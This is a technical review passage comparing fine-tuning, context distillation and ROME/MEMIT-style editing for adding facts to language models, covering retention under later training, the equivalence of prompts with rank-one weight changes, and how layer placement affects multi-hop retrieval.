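### Twenty facts in a row

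O'Neill used each of five methods to add twenty facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another. Two methods were ordinary fine-tuning, one on the bare sentence in two simple framings and the other on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers and worked implications. The other three were forms of context distillation. For each fact, O'Neill trained a LoRA adapter for 192 steps and merged it into the model before starting on the next fact.

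The table shows strict accuracy in per cent. The first column comes from a separate test in which no facts were added afterwards. The second column shows accuracy on the earlier facts after the twentieth write, excluding the counterfactual questions.

| Method | Just after writing | After twenty writes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, repeated statement | 61 | 1 |
| Off-policy distillation | 71–72 | 14 |
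| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 77–78 | 27 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 77–78 | 32 |
| Fine-tuning, varied examples | 71–72 | 46 |

Training on the repeated statement mostly taught the model to recite it. In the separate test, this method's lenient score was 26 points above its strict score, compared with 2 to 4 points for the other methods. In the sequence, the model trained this way answered 65% of questions about a fact correctly before training on any later facts, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the 1%.

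### Is distillation still the better method?

In the table, on-policy distillation started about six points ahead of fine-tuning on varied examples and finished at least 14 points behind. This seems to count against the claim by Padmanabhan and colleagues, in their work on DiSC, that distillation-based updates are "a strong and underexplored avenue in continual learning".

But the methods differ in more than their loss functions. The fine-tuned model learned from prepared examples that spelled out implications, whereas the distilled models learned from answers that the teacher or the student had written. The methods also changed the weights by different amounts. By the twentieth fact, the distilled models were looping in 35% to 46% of their outputs, and their scores on general tests had dropped from roughly 80% to between 42% and 49%.

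Much of this damage probably came from the teacher, which can be either a frozen copy of the original model or the most recently updated model. If the updated model is the teacher, the student learns any faults it has picked up, then becomes the next teacher. O'Neill compared the two choices in a second set of experiments, with a different training budget and different questions. With a frozen teacher, the model answered 54% of questions about earlier facts correctly after twenty writes, and its general score rose by 2 points. With a changing teacher, it answered 21% correctly (34% if answers that hit the length limit are excluded), and its general score fell by 31 points. The best fine-tuned model in this set answered 53% correctly, but its general score fell by 16 points.

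Another experiment gave fine-tuning and off-policy distillation the same kinds of training data and continued to one hundred facts. These are the percentages for earlier facts, with ranges that cover LoRA and full fine-tuning:

| Loss | Repeated statement | Varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8.6–11.7 | 33.0–37.7 |
| Off-policy distillation | 25.0–29.4 | 38.5–43.7 |

Distillation does better here with both kinds of data. O'Neill treats these figures as descriptive, partly because each condition had its own learning rate. Even so, they make it hard to judge distillation by the 14% and 46% in the earlier table. Varied data and a frozen teacher seem to matter more than the choice of loss, and even with the best combination, the model lost about half of what it had learned.

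### The later facts do the damage

In the twenty-fact test, the same method wrote each fact and all the facts after it, so a low score could mean either that the method stores facts that are easily lost or that it damages what the weights already hold. To distinguish these explanations, O'Neill stored 24 facts with each of the two fine-tuning methods, then added ten more with either one. The comparison used only questions that the model had answered correctly immediately after storage with both methods.

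| How the model learned the fact | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Switching the method used to teach the later facts changed retention by 37.6 points on average, while switching the method used for the original fact changed it by only 2.4 points, which could easily be chance. The difference between 1% and 46% in the first test therefore mostly reflects what nineteen rounds of each method do to a model, and is little evidence of how firmly either method stores a fact.

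A smaller version of this experiment included distillation. After the model learned fifteen more facts, retention fell by 37.0 points when those facts came as repeated statements, 6.7 as varied examples, and 1.9 through on-policy distillation. It rose by 2.4 with off-policy distillation. The test covered only five stored facts, so the last three results are too close to rank, but there is no sign that distillation is especially destructive.

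The repeated statements may do general damage instead of overwriting particular facts. Even when the relevant fact was in its prompt, the model scored 45.5 points lower on questions after the repeated statements than after the varied examples.

### Unanswerable but not erased

A model that fails every question about a fact may still have traces of it. O'Neill looked for them by measuring the probability of the original sentence $s$ at three times: before the model learned the fact, just after, and at the end of the sequence. The retained share of the gain is

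$$R = \frac{\log p_{\text{end}}(s) - \log p_{\text{before}}(s)}{\log p_{\text{after}}(s) - \log p_{\text{before}}(s)}.$$

In the repeated-statement runs, 54 facts failed every question under strict grading. Their median $R$ was 69%. Sentences the model had never been taught also became somewhat more probable, and correcting for this lowers the median to 57%.

These are shares of a gain in log-probability, so they are less reassuring than they look. Suppose that learning a fact raises the log-probability of its sentence from −40 to −10, and that later writes lower it to −19.3. $R$ is then 69%. The sentence is still about a billion times more probable than at the start, but about 11,000 times less probable than it was just after training. The measure shows that later writes didn't erase the sentence, but not that the weights still hold anything that could support an inference, especially for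 facts that the model had mainly learned to recite.

Of 327 wrong answers about these forgotten facts, 225 contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. After training on varied examples, this happened in only about 1% of wrong answers. O'Neill concludes that the forgotten facts remain largely stored but the model can no longer access them. The relearning results fit this conclusion less well, because a stored fact might be expected to return quickly. The model failed to relearn one forgotten fact in all the allotted training, while it learned a new fact in eight steps. O'Neill suggests that the newer content has to be displaced first, but very few facts were available for this test.

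Even before any overwriting, the model often failed to recall or use the injected facts. O'Neill wrote pairs of facts into the model with varied examples and asked questions that needed both. The model answered 32% correctly, compared with 91% when both facts were in the prompt. When asked to state just one of the facts, it gave the right content 34% of the time. Gao and colleagues got much better results on questions that combine new facts, but they used a larger model that was trained on multi-hop questions and could write out its reasoning.

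In-context facts held up better under the same updates. After twenty writes with varied examples, accuracy on new facts given in the prompt fell from 83% to 74%, a smaller drop than on the general tests. Putting forgotten facts back into the prompt raised accuracy on application and composition questions about them to 77%. A model that had never learned the facts could have used the prompt equally well, so this result doesn't show that the stored copy helped.

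### Edited facts under later fine-tuning

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares how well edited facts and facts the model already knew survive fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang made 50 counterfactual edits to GPT-2 XL and chose 100 other facts that the model knew well. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, factual statements, film-review classification or instruction data, after removing text that overlapped with the tested facts.

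Facts edited in with ROME and MEMIT survived fine-tuning on web text, classification and instructions less often than facts the model already knew. After fine-tuning, the model still gave the right answer for about 80% of the facts it already knew, and most of that loss had occurred by the end of editing, before fine-tuning began. MEMIT, which made ten edits at a time, did worse than ROME. One ROME edit changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The probability of "Apple" was 0.992 after the edit, 0.297 after less than half a pass through the web text, and 0.049 after 1.2 passes.

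A high probability is evidently no sign of durability. On average, the edited answers started above 99% and the model's own answers at around 60%, yet the model's own answers lasted better. In a similar test on Llama3-8B with instruction data, these shares of facts survived:

| Editing method | Edited facts | The model's own facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
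| MALMEN, a hypernetwork method | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as facts the model already had, so changing weights directly doesn't necessarily produce a fragile fact. ROME also did unusually well when the later training consisted of short factual statements. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME's edits depend on the format used to make them, whereas the model learned its own facts from many different wordings.

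They also suspect that edits are fragile because each sits in one place. When they fine-tuned only GPT-2 XL's layers after the fortieth, well above the edit, edited facts survived as often as the model's own facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for AlphaEdit on Llama2. Of 100 edits, 96% worked before fine-tuning and 98% after fine-tuning all layers, but only 66% worked after fine-tuning just the edited layers and 72% after fine-tuning just the others. Leaving the edited layers alone therefore doesn't guarantee that edits survive, possibly because training fewer layers changes each of them more. The outcome varies greatly between models and methods. On a stricter test, LoRA fine-tuning cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama2 from 93.2% to 50.5%, but that of 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J only from 99.1% to 84.5%.

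### Reversing many edits with one mask

When an edit faded, the original answer rarely came back. For example, after an edit naming "Apple" as the developer of Windows Mobile faded, the model answered "Intel", and the original answer, "Microsoft", stayed improbable. Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the earlier knowledge. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion by deliberately removing edits.

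Researchers trained a mask that sets a fixed set of weights in an edited matrix to zero. For ROME, they trained it on 3,000 different edits at once to make the original object more probable than the new one while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible. They then applied the same mask to edits it had not been trained on.

| Method and model | Weights masked | Unseen edits reversed |
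|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% |

The percentages of masked weights refer to one matrix. MEMIT edits several matrices, so on GPT-2 XL the MEMIT mask covered only 0.9% of all edited weights. The ROME mask also reversed 77% of GPT-2 XL edits involving types of relation that were absent from the mask's training, but only 59% of such edits on LLaMA.

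A mask trained on other facts can't supply the original answer for a fact it wasn't trained on, so that answer must still be available elsewhere in the model. Fine-tuning on unrelated text doesn't specifically push the model back toward the original answer, which may be why Wen and Zhang rarely saw it return.

Holmov and colleagues also measured how much each layer added to the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times its usual amount, and attention in later layers added far more than normal to the new answer, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed attention's extra contribution, and when they kept it in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that the edits outweigh the old fact without overwriting it. This agrees with earlier evidence from Hase and colleagues that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere.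 Holmov and colleagues didn't try the mask on distilled facts, so their experiment doesn't show whether those would be harder to remove.

### No common test

No published study appears to put distilled facts and rank-one edits through the same later training. O'Neill did not test any locate-and-edit method, and neither Wen and Zhang nor Cheng and colleagues tested distillation. Gao and colleagues used distillation and AlphaEdit to add the same batches of facts, but they added each later batch with the same method as the earlier ones, so the later updates differed between the two methods. O'Neill's results show how much the method used for later updates can affect whether earlier facts survive.

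If Wen and Zhang are right that facts last longer when a model learns them in many wordings, distilled facts should outlast ROME edits. Testing this would require adding the same facts to copies of one model, some by distillation and others with ROME, checking that each copy can use them, and then giving every copy identical further training.

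## Context as a temporary rank-one weight change

Putting a fact in the prompt doesn't change the weights, but its effect is mathematically close to that of a weight change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that for one token in one transformer block, removing the context and adding a certain rank-one matrix to the MLP's first weight matrix gives exactly the same output as keeping the context. ROME also adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP, but because the proof covers only one token in one block, it doesn't show that an edit can do whatever a prompt does. This limit suggests a way to think about context distillation.

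### One token in one block

Within a block, the context can affect the MLP only through attention's output at the token being processed. Let $a$ be that output without the context and $a+d$ the output with it, so $d$ is the context's entire contribution. Here $W$ is the MLP's first matrix, whereas in ROME's formula it is the second.

To remove the context without changing the result, we need a matrix $M$ for which $(W+M)a = W(a+d)$, or more simply $Ma = Wd$. One solution is

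$$M = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $a$ gives $Wd$, because the two factors of $a^{\top}a$ cancel. $M$ has rank one and is defined whenever $a$ isn't zero. The rest of the MLP then receives the same numbers as it would with the context.

Many other matrices satisfy $Ma = Wd$. This one has the smallest sum of squared entries and has no effect on any input at right angles to $a$.

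Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit because the model never computes it. The model's output with the context is the same as the output it would give without the context if its weights were changed. The proof holds even for an untrained network with random weights, and it still holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. So we can't learn from the theorem alone how a trained model uses a fact in its prompt.

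### Skip connections and whole models

In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries attention's output around the MLP. Changing $W$ corrects what the MLP adds to the stream, but the stream still lacks $d$. A block with a skip connection therefore needs both a rank-one change to $W$ and the addition of $d$ to the bias vector at the end of the MLP.

The result extends to a stack of blocks. Once the first block's output matches, the second block receives the right input and can be corrected in the same way, and so on. On a 10-layer transformer trained for linear regression, the outputs of the two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

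Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, published a version in December 2025 that covers every token position, every block and the usual placement of layer normalisation, which rescales a vector before the MLP reads it. Let $f$ and $g_i$ be the vectors that the MLP reads without and with the context, where $i$ is the token's position, and let $p$ and $q_i$ be the corresponding vectors in the residual stream before rescaling. The changes are

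$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W(g_i-f)\,f^{\top}}{f^{\top}f}, \qquad \Delta b'_i = q_i - p.$$

The two differences are the same vector unless the model uses normalisation, in which case the matrix has to make up for one and the bias for the other. The index $i$ matters more for the comparison with editing, because each position needs its own change. Innocenti and Achour checked the formulas only on small linear-regression transformers and for a single step of token generation.

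Many current models have no bias vector to change. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that in models such as Llama and Falcon, a second rank-one change, to the MLP's last matrix, can replace the bias change. If $y$ is the vector entering that matrix, the change is $d\,y^{\top}/(y^{\top}y)$. In Gemma, part of the correction goes into a vector that scales the MLP's output.

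A test of this used Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and a prompt that asked for a Martian weather forecast by an annoyed robot. Each step used newly computed weights that absorbed the prompt and all the text generated so far. At 32-bit precision, the altered model chose the same token as the original every time. At 16-bit precision, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and on all of them with a more stable formula.

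The equivalence therefore holds in the kind of model people use, but a 10-layer model writing a 20-token answer would need at least 200 separate matrix changes. Goldwaser and colleagues also point out that infinitely many sets of changes would give the same output, and that being able to describe a prompt as a set of weight changes doesn't show that the model works this way.

### The same form as a ROME edit

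If $C$, the covariance of ordinary keys, is the identity matrix, ROME's change for a key $k$ and value $v$ is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}.$$

Setting $k=a$ and $v=W(a+d)$ turns $v-Wk$ into $Wd$, so when $C$ is the identity, ROME's formula gives the implicit change for a prompt. Dherin and colleagues show that every rank-one solution has the form $(Wd)w^{\top}/(w^{\top}a)$ for some vector $w$ with $w^{\top}a \neq 0$. The smallest solution uses $w=a$, while ROME's formula uses $w=C^{-1}a$ to reduce the disturbance to other keys. Even when $C$ is not the identity, the two solutions agree on $a$, the input they were built for, though they differ on other inputs.

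The resemblance is even closer for models without biases, because the second change modifies the same matrix that ROME edits. ROME's formula gives this change when $C$ is the identity, the key is $y$, and the value is the old output plus $d$.

Dherin and colleagues suggest that editing methods may intervene on "the same fundamental mechanism that the model uses for self-adaptation". The algebra is weak support for this, because a rank-one change can give any matrix a new output for one particular input. The procedures also differ in almost everything except the form of the change:

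| | Change equivalent to a prompt | ROME edit | Context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | First MLP matrix, plus a correction at the MLP's output | Second MLP matrix | Whichever weights the developer trains |
| Target | What attention adds when the context is present | A value fitted to make the new object likely after one prompt | The teacher's probabilities on the transfer set |
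| Layers | All | One | Often all |
| Lifetime | Recomputed for each token | Fixed | Fixed |

### One query or every query

Written out, the tempting argument runs as follows:

1. A prompt acts as a rank-one weight change.
2. ROME makes a rank-one weight change.
3. Therefore ROME can do what a prompt does.

The claim about prompts is true of one token in one simplified block. In a full model, the prompt corresponds to at least one change per layer, and these changes differ from token to token. The claim about ROME is true without qualification, but it concerns a single matrix that stays the same for all later questions. The argument therefore moves from "for each query there is a suitable change" to "there is a change suitable for every query", which does not follow.

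A small example shows the gap. Let $W$ be the identity matrix and let the context be the news about Robert Sterling. One query asks who runs McDonald's, and another asks for the slogan of the company that Sterling leads. Suppose that at the last token of the first query $a=(1,0)$ and $d=(0,1)$, and at the last token of the second $a=(0,1)$ and $d=(0.5,0)$. The change for the first query is

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

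Adding $M_1$ to the weights turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$, just as the context would. For the slogan query, the context would turn $(0,1)$ into $(0.5,1)$, but $M_1$ maps $(0,1)$ to zero and leaves the query unchanged, so the model answers as it would without the news in its context.

A matrix that serves both queries does exist:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

$M$ is the only matrix that works for both queries, and its rank is two, so no rank-one change can replace the context for both. Suppose a third query has $a=(1,1)$ and is unrelated to the context, so the context makes no difference and $d=(0,0)$. $M$ would still add $(0.5,1)$ to the result, so no fixed change of any rank gives the correct result for all three queries.

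Real layers have far more dimensions, but a fixed edit still has to work for every query. It can produce all the required corrections exactly only if they are compatible with one another, for example if $d$ is always the same linear function of $a$.

The example refutes the argument, but it doesn't prove that a ROME edit can't propagate. Questions that are identical up to and including the name "McDonald's" share the same key, but later layers can use the new value differently for each question. Whether they do is an empirical question, and ROME's low scores on ripple-effect tests are the relevant evidence.

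In some architectures, one fixed change can replace a context exactly. In *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that ordinary attention uses to weight tokens. In linear attention, the context adds a fixed matrix to a running total, and each later token multiplies that total by its own query vector. Storing the matrix as a new bias term reproduces the context's effect for all queries. In general, they couldn't do this by changing the layer's existing weights, because an all-zero input adds nothing to the total whatever those weights are, but the context still would. For ordinary softmax attention, which they tested in GPT-2, the conversion is only approximate.

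### Distillation as a compromise

This suggests a description of context distillation. Each query in the transfer set has its own weight changes that would reproduce the teacher exactly, and training looks for one fixed change $\Delta$ that comes close for all of them:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{q} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta}(\cdot\mid c,q)\,\|\,p_{\theta+\Delta}(\cdot\mid q)\big),$$

where $c$ is the context and $\theta$ the original weights. This is an interpretation, not a theorem about what training does. The distillation program never computes the query-specific changes. It compares output probabilities, so it may settle on a change that resembles none of them, and it may alter attention matrices as well as MLPs.

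The description does fit earlier experiments in which the choice of transfer set was important. A weight change fitted to direct questions won't necessarily work for multi-hop ones, and Gao and colleagues' student models did much better on multi-hop questions after training on multi-hop examples.

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation on a single query with distillation on many, using Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and 100 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Every method applied a rank-eight change to the MLP's second matrix in each layer. Each score is the word overlap with the reference answers, divided by the overlap achieved with the passage in the prompt.

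| How they obtained the change | Score | Seconds per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the test question itself | 0.988 | 9 |
| Distillation on 20 other questions | 0.506 | 129 |
| Distillation on 50 other questions | 0.601 | 312 |
| Distillation on 100 other questions | 0.650 | 631 |
| Hypernetwork | 0.866 | 0.09 |

It is easy to match the prompt's effect on one known query, but much harder to produce a weight change that works on unseen queries. The comparison shows less than it seems to, because a student trained on the test question has seen the teacher's answer and may have memorised it. Any method that overfits would show the same pattern.

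The last row is more informative because it shows that a fixed weight change can recover most of the prompt's benefit, even with the same rank and in the same matrices as the others. A hypernetwork, trained on many other passages to imitate distillation, produced this change after reading the passage once. Ordinary distillation on 100 questions didn't find such a change, so lack of room in the weights can't explain its whole shortfall. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the hypernetwork has in effect learned from a much wider range of queries, but say its changes may also make the model treat every later query as being about the passage.

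A newer generator, CLIK, also produces one weight change per document and reuses it for all questions. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIK does better than earlier hypernetworks but worse than the same model with the document in its prompt.

### Turning prompts into fixed changes

A more direct test of the compromise idea is to compute the query-specific changes and combine them, as Dherin and colleagues did for a one-block transformer trained on linear regression. They used least squares to find the matrix that best reproduced the changes for up to 100 queries with the same context. With few queries, the matrix worked much better on those queries than on new ones. The gap narrowed as they added queries, and the outputs on new queries approached those of the model that had the context.

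Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, applied the method to Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. They ran the model with and without an instruction on the same examples, recorded the differences in each layer and solved for one fixed correction. If the columns of $A$ are the vectors $a$ for the different tokens and the columns of $D$ are the vectors $d$, the correction to $W$ is

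$$\Delta W = W D A^{\top}\,(AA^{\top}+\rho I)^{-1},$$

where $\rho$ sets the penalty on large changes. This has the same form as MEMIT's formula, with $A$ as the new keys, $W(A+D)$ as the new values and $\rho I$ in place of the covariance of old keys. The method therefore combines an editing formula with a target taken, as in distillation, from the model that has the context.

In the toy example with three queries and $\rho=0$, the formula gives each query only part of what it needs:

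| Query | Needed correction | Correction from the fixed change |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs McDonald's | (0, 1) | (−0.17, 0.67) |
| Slogan of Sterling's company | (0.5, 0) | (0.33, −0.33) |
| Unrelated | (0, 0) | (0.17, 0.33) |

The compromise worked well for simple instructions. After fitting on ten examples, the model added or multiplied three single-digit numbers without being told which to do, and got every held-out case right. It did worse at naming a country's capital, getting 47.6% right, compared with 79.0% when the instruction was in the prompt.

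Mazzawi and colleagues also tried new facts, in the form of invented dictionaries that paired keys with values. With the dictionary in its prompt, the model answered every question correctly at all sizes. They tested the fixed changes on the question wordings used for fitting and on different ones:

| Entries in the dictionary | Same wordings | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
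| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The new wordings were ordinary paraphrases, such as asking what the dictionary stored under a key instead of asking for the key's value. They required no inference, but the fixed change for 32 entries failed on more than half of them. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest tuning the penalty $\rho$. Fitting to a wider range of wordings might also help, as extra queries did in the regression experiment. With the dictionary in the prompt, attention computes a new $d$ for each new wording, whereas the fixed change stays as it was fitted to the old wordings.

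## Whether distilled, edited and in-context facts are stored and retrieved alike

The tests with invented dictionaries showed only that the model behaves differently with facts in its prompt than with facts in its weights. Determining whether it also retrieves them differently requires examining its internals. A literature search up to December 2026 found no study that does this for context-distilled facts, though one may exist. The available evidence comes from studies of locate-and-edit methods, ordinary fine-tuning and prompts.

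### What "alike" would mean

Two facts are stored alike if the same parts of the model hold them. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, provide a way to test this. They take one component $C$, such as the MLP in a particular layer, give it the weights it has after training, leave the rest of the model as it was, and measure how much the right answer gains:

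$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R.$$

$R$ is a score for the right answer, such as its log-probability, and $W_C$ and $W'_C$ are the component's weights before and after training. If a distilled copy and a ROME-edited copy of the same model had high values of $I_C$ in the same components, they would be storing the fact in the same place.

For an in-context fact, $W'_C$ equals $W_C$, so the score is zero everywhere. Attention reads the fact from the prompt's tokens, which are absent when the fact is distilled. On this definition, the model can't store a distilled fact and an in-context fact alike. This holds even though a prompt is equivalent to a rank-one change, because the model never makes that change.

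Retrieval could still be alike after some point in the computation. Suppose the model processes "the chief executive of McDonald's" once with the news about Sterling in its prompt and once after distillation. If an experimenter can swap the two runs' internal vectors at layer 20 without changing the model's output, the later layers treat the two facts the same way. The test has to include questions that require an inference, because two vectors could both lead to "Robert Sterling" and otherwise differ.

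### From equal scores to a shared mechanism

It is tempting to infer shared retrieval from ripple-effect scores:

1. A distilled fact scores about as well on ripple-effect questions as the same fact in the prompt.
2. If the model retrieved both facts in the same way, their scores would be about equal.
3. Therefore the model probably retrieves both in the same way.

Equal scores are not good evidence that two methods store and retrieve a fact alike, because different mechanisms can produce them. For example, a model could correctly give the slogan of Robert Sterling's company in at least three ways. A prompted model's attention can carry "McDonald's" from the news item to the question. A distilled model may have learned to go from Sterling to McDonald's through its MLPs, or it may have stored the slogan as a separate fact if the transfer set stated it.

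Average scores also don't show which questions a model gets right. Two methods that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly may get the same 60 right, or have as few as 20 correct answers in common. Comparing them question by question would be more informative, but distillation complicates this too, because it trains the student to copy the teacher's errors as well as its correct answers.

Training on multi-hop questions makes the inference even weaker, because it can teach the answers directly. Feng and colleagues measured this with ordinary fine-tuning on OLMo-7b. They assigned an animal to each city and invented two relations, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model first learned the facts about cities, then their implications about animals. They then added the weight change from the second stage to another copy of the model, which had learned different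 cities for the same people.

The combined model should name the animal of each person's new city if the second stage taught only the rule, and the old animal if it taught only the answers. The score is the animal's average rank among the possible answers, where 0 is best and random guessing gives about 9. Adding the weight change improved the rank of the new animals from 9.13 to 1.13, but also that of the old ones from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had learned the rule and memorised some of the answers. Gao and colleagues' multi-hop student models may have done the same, in unknown proportions.

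Context distillation may preserve the way the teacher retrieves a fact, because the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. It already has whatever machinery the teacher uses to get from a company to its slogan, so training may only need to add the missing link, without changing that machinery. Two studies of distillation into smaller models give less reason to expect this, since a smaller student can't simply keep the teacher's computation. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that the early layers of DistilGPT-2 attend to the previous token more than those of its teacher, GPT-2. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training term that aligns the student's internal components with the teacher's, and students trained this way did better than students trained on outputs alone.

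Different scores are easier to interpret, but they don't show much about storage either. If a model with the fact in its prompt scores higher than one edited with ROME on the same questions, the cause could be where the fact is stored, how later layers use it, or merely whether the edit worked. Scores also vary widely within a single method. When Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on MQuAKE, switching the training questions from direct to multi-hop changed the score more than switching from ROME to distillation on direct questions.

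### The same training, different retrieval

Scores can differ even when the facts were learned equally well. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this with ordinary fine-tuning, mainly on the small model Pythia-410M. They first trained one copy on invented capitals written only as statements, and another on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as "The capital of X is Y."

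Both copies correctly completed "The capital of X is" for over 99% of the new facts they were tested on. When the request was "- Capital of X:", a form neither had seen, the copy trained only on statements was never right, while the other was right 97.7% of the time. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help. Jang and colleagues also compared the probabilities the two copies gave to the right answers after "The capital of X is" and found no detectable difference. The copies seem to have learned the new facts equally well, so the gap comes from what they had learned earlier about responding to requests.

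To find out what blocked the answer, they ran the statement-only copy on the list request but replaced the hidden state at the last token before the answer with the one the model produces after "The capital of X is". Accuracy rose from 0.000 to 0.963. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on the familiar wording from 0.997 to 0.023. Replacement states from other facts worked almost as well, with accuracy of 0.951 for a state from another country's capital and 0.946 for one from a question about currencies. The replacement state evidently carried something like an instruction to answer, and the fact itself came from elsewhere in the model.

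The swap is a little less remarkable than it looks, because it took place in layer 4, where much of the state still reflects the last token, and rewriting the request to end in "is" also raised accuracy, to 0.948. A further experiment by Jang and colleagues is harder to dismiss. They trained the model on the same sentences, but during training they shifted the state before the answer towards the state that another request form produces. They then tested the model normally on "The capital of X:", a form they hadn't used to compute the shift.

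| Model | No shift in training | Random shift | Shift towards another request form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.024 | 0.100 | 0.943 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.266 | 0.332 | 0.904 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.482 | 0.722 | 0.993 |

The state a model is in when it learns a fact affects how it can retrieve the fact later. Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer 60% of list requests without any intervention, and even a random shift helped a good deal. Models with broader training probably depend less on the exact wording.

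These experiments include neither ROME nor distillation, but they suggest one way the two could differ. ROME uses a single prompt, while a distilled student usually trains on several kinds of request. The student might therefore learn to retrieve the fact from more starting points, even if both methods store the fact in the same layers.

Earlier work had also found that a model can have a fact without being able to produce it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model trained on invented biographies predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost no questions about the other half. It answered more of them when the original training included more varied biographies. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) uses the term "inert" for facts that a model can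 recall but not generalise from. In that paper, recall was a worse predictor of generalisation than whether a linear function could read the fact from the model's vectors before fine-tuning.

### Too early or too late for the next step

Two-hop questions give more direct evidence about where in a model a fact has to be. To say who runs the company that sells the Big Mac, a model has to get to McDonald's first and then to Robert Sterling. He et al. edited different layers of GPT-J with ROME, the only editing or training method they tested, and asked MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact was either the first step or the second. The two-hop columns give the percentage of correct answers. The specificity scores come from a separate test on CounterFact.

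| Edited layers | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

By layer 20, the layers that could take the second step have already run, so an edit there comes too late to serve as the first. An edit in layer 5 comes too early to serve as the second step, a problem that He and colleagues call "hopping too late". Late edits also fail more often on reworded direct questions, and dividing two-step accuracy by accuracy on those questions makes the pattern clearer. The result is 31% for layer 5 and 10% for layer 20 when the edit is the first step, and 5% for layer 5 and 36% for layer 20 when it is the second.

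Redundant Editing, which copies the edit into six layers, gained 15.5 points, all from questions where the edited fact was the second step and the edit's new object was therefore the answer. Specificity also fell to 17.0, meaning the model preferred the new object to the right one for 83% of neighbouring subjects. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model giving the new object too readily. When the edited fact was the first step, the new object was the wrong answer, and the six copies did slightly worse than a single edit in layer 5. In over half of the cases where the right answer would otherwise have come first, the new object came first instead.

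Feng and colleagues found a similar division between layers using fine-tuning instead of editing. They trained OLMo-7b on new facts while keeping some of its 32 layers fixed. In one set of questions, the model needed the new fact for the first step of the answer. For example, after learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo, it had to say what language people in John Doe's city speak. In the other set, it needed the new fact for the second step. After learning that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, it had to name the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple. The scores are again average ranks, so lower is better.

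| Layers kept fixed | The new facts themselves | Inference with the new fact first | Inference with the new fact second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.1–9.2 | 9.3 | 9.5 |

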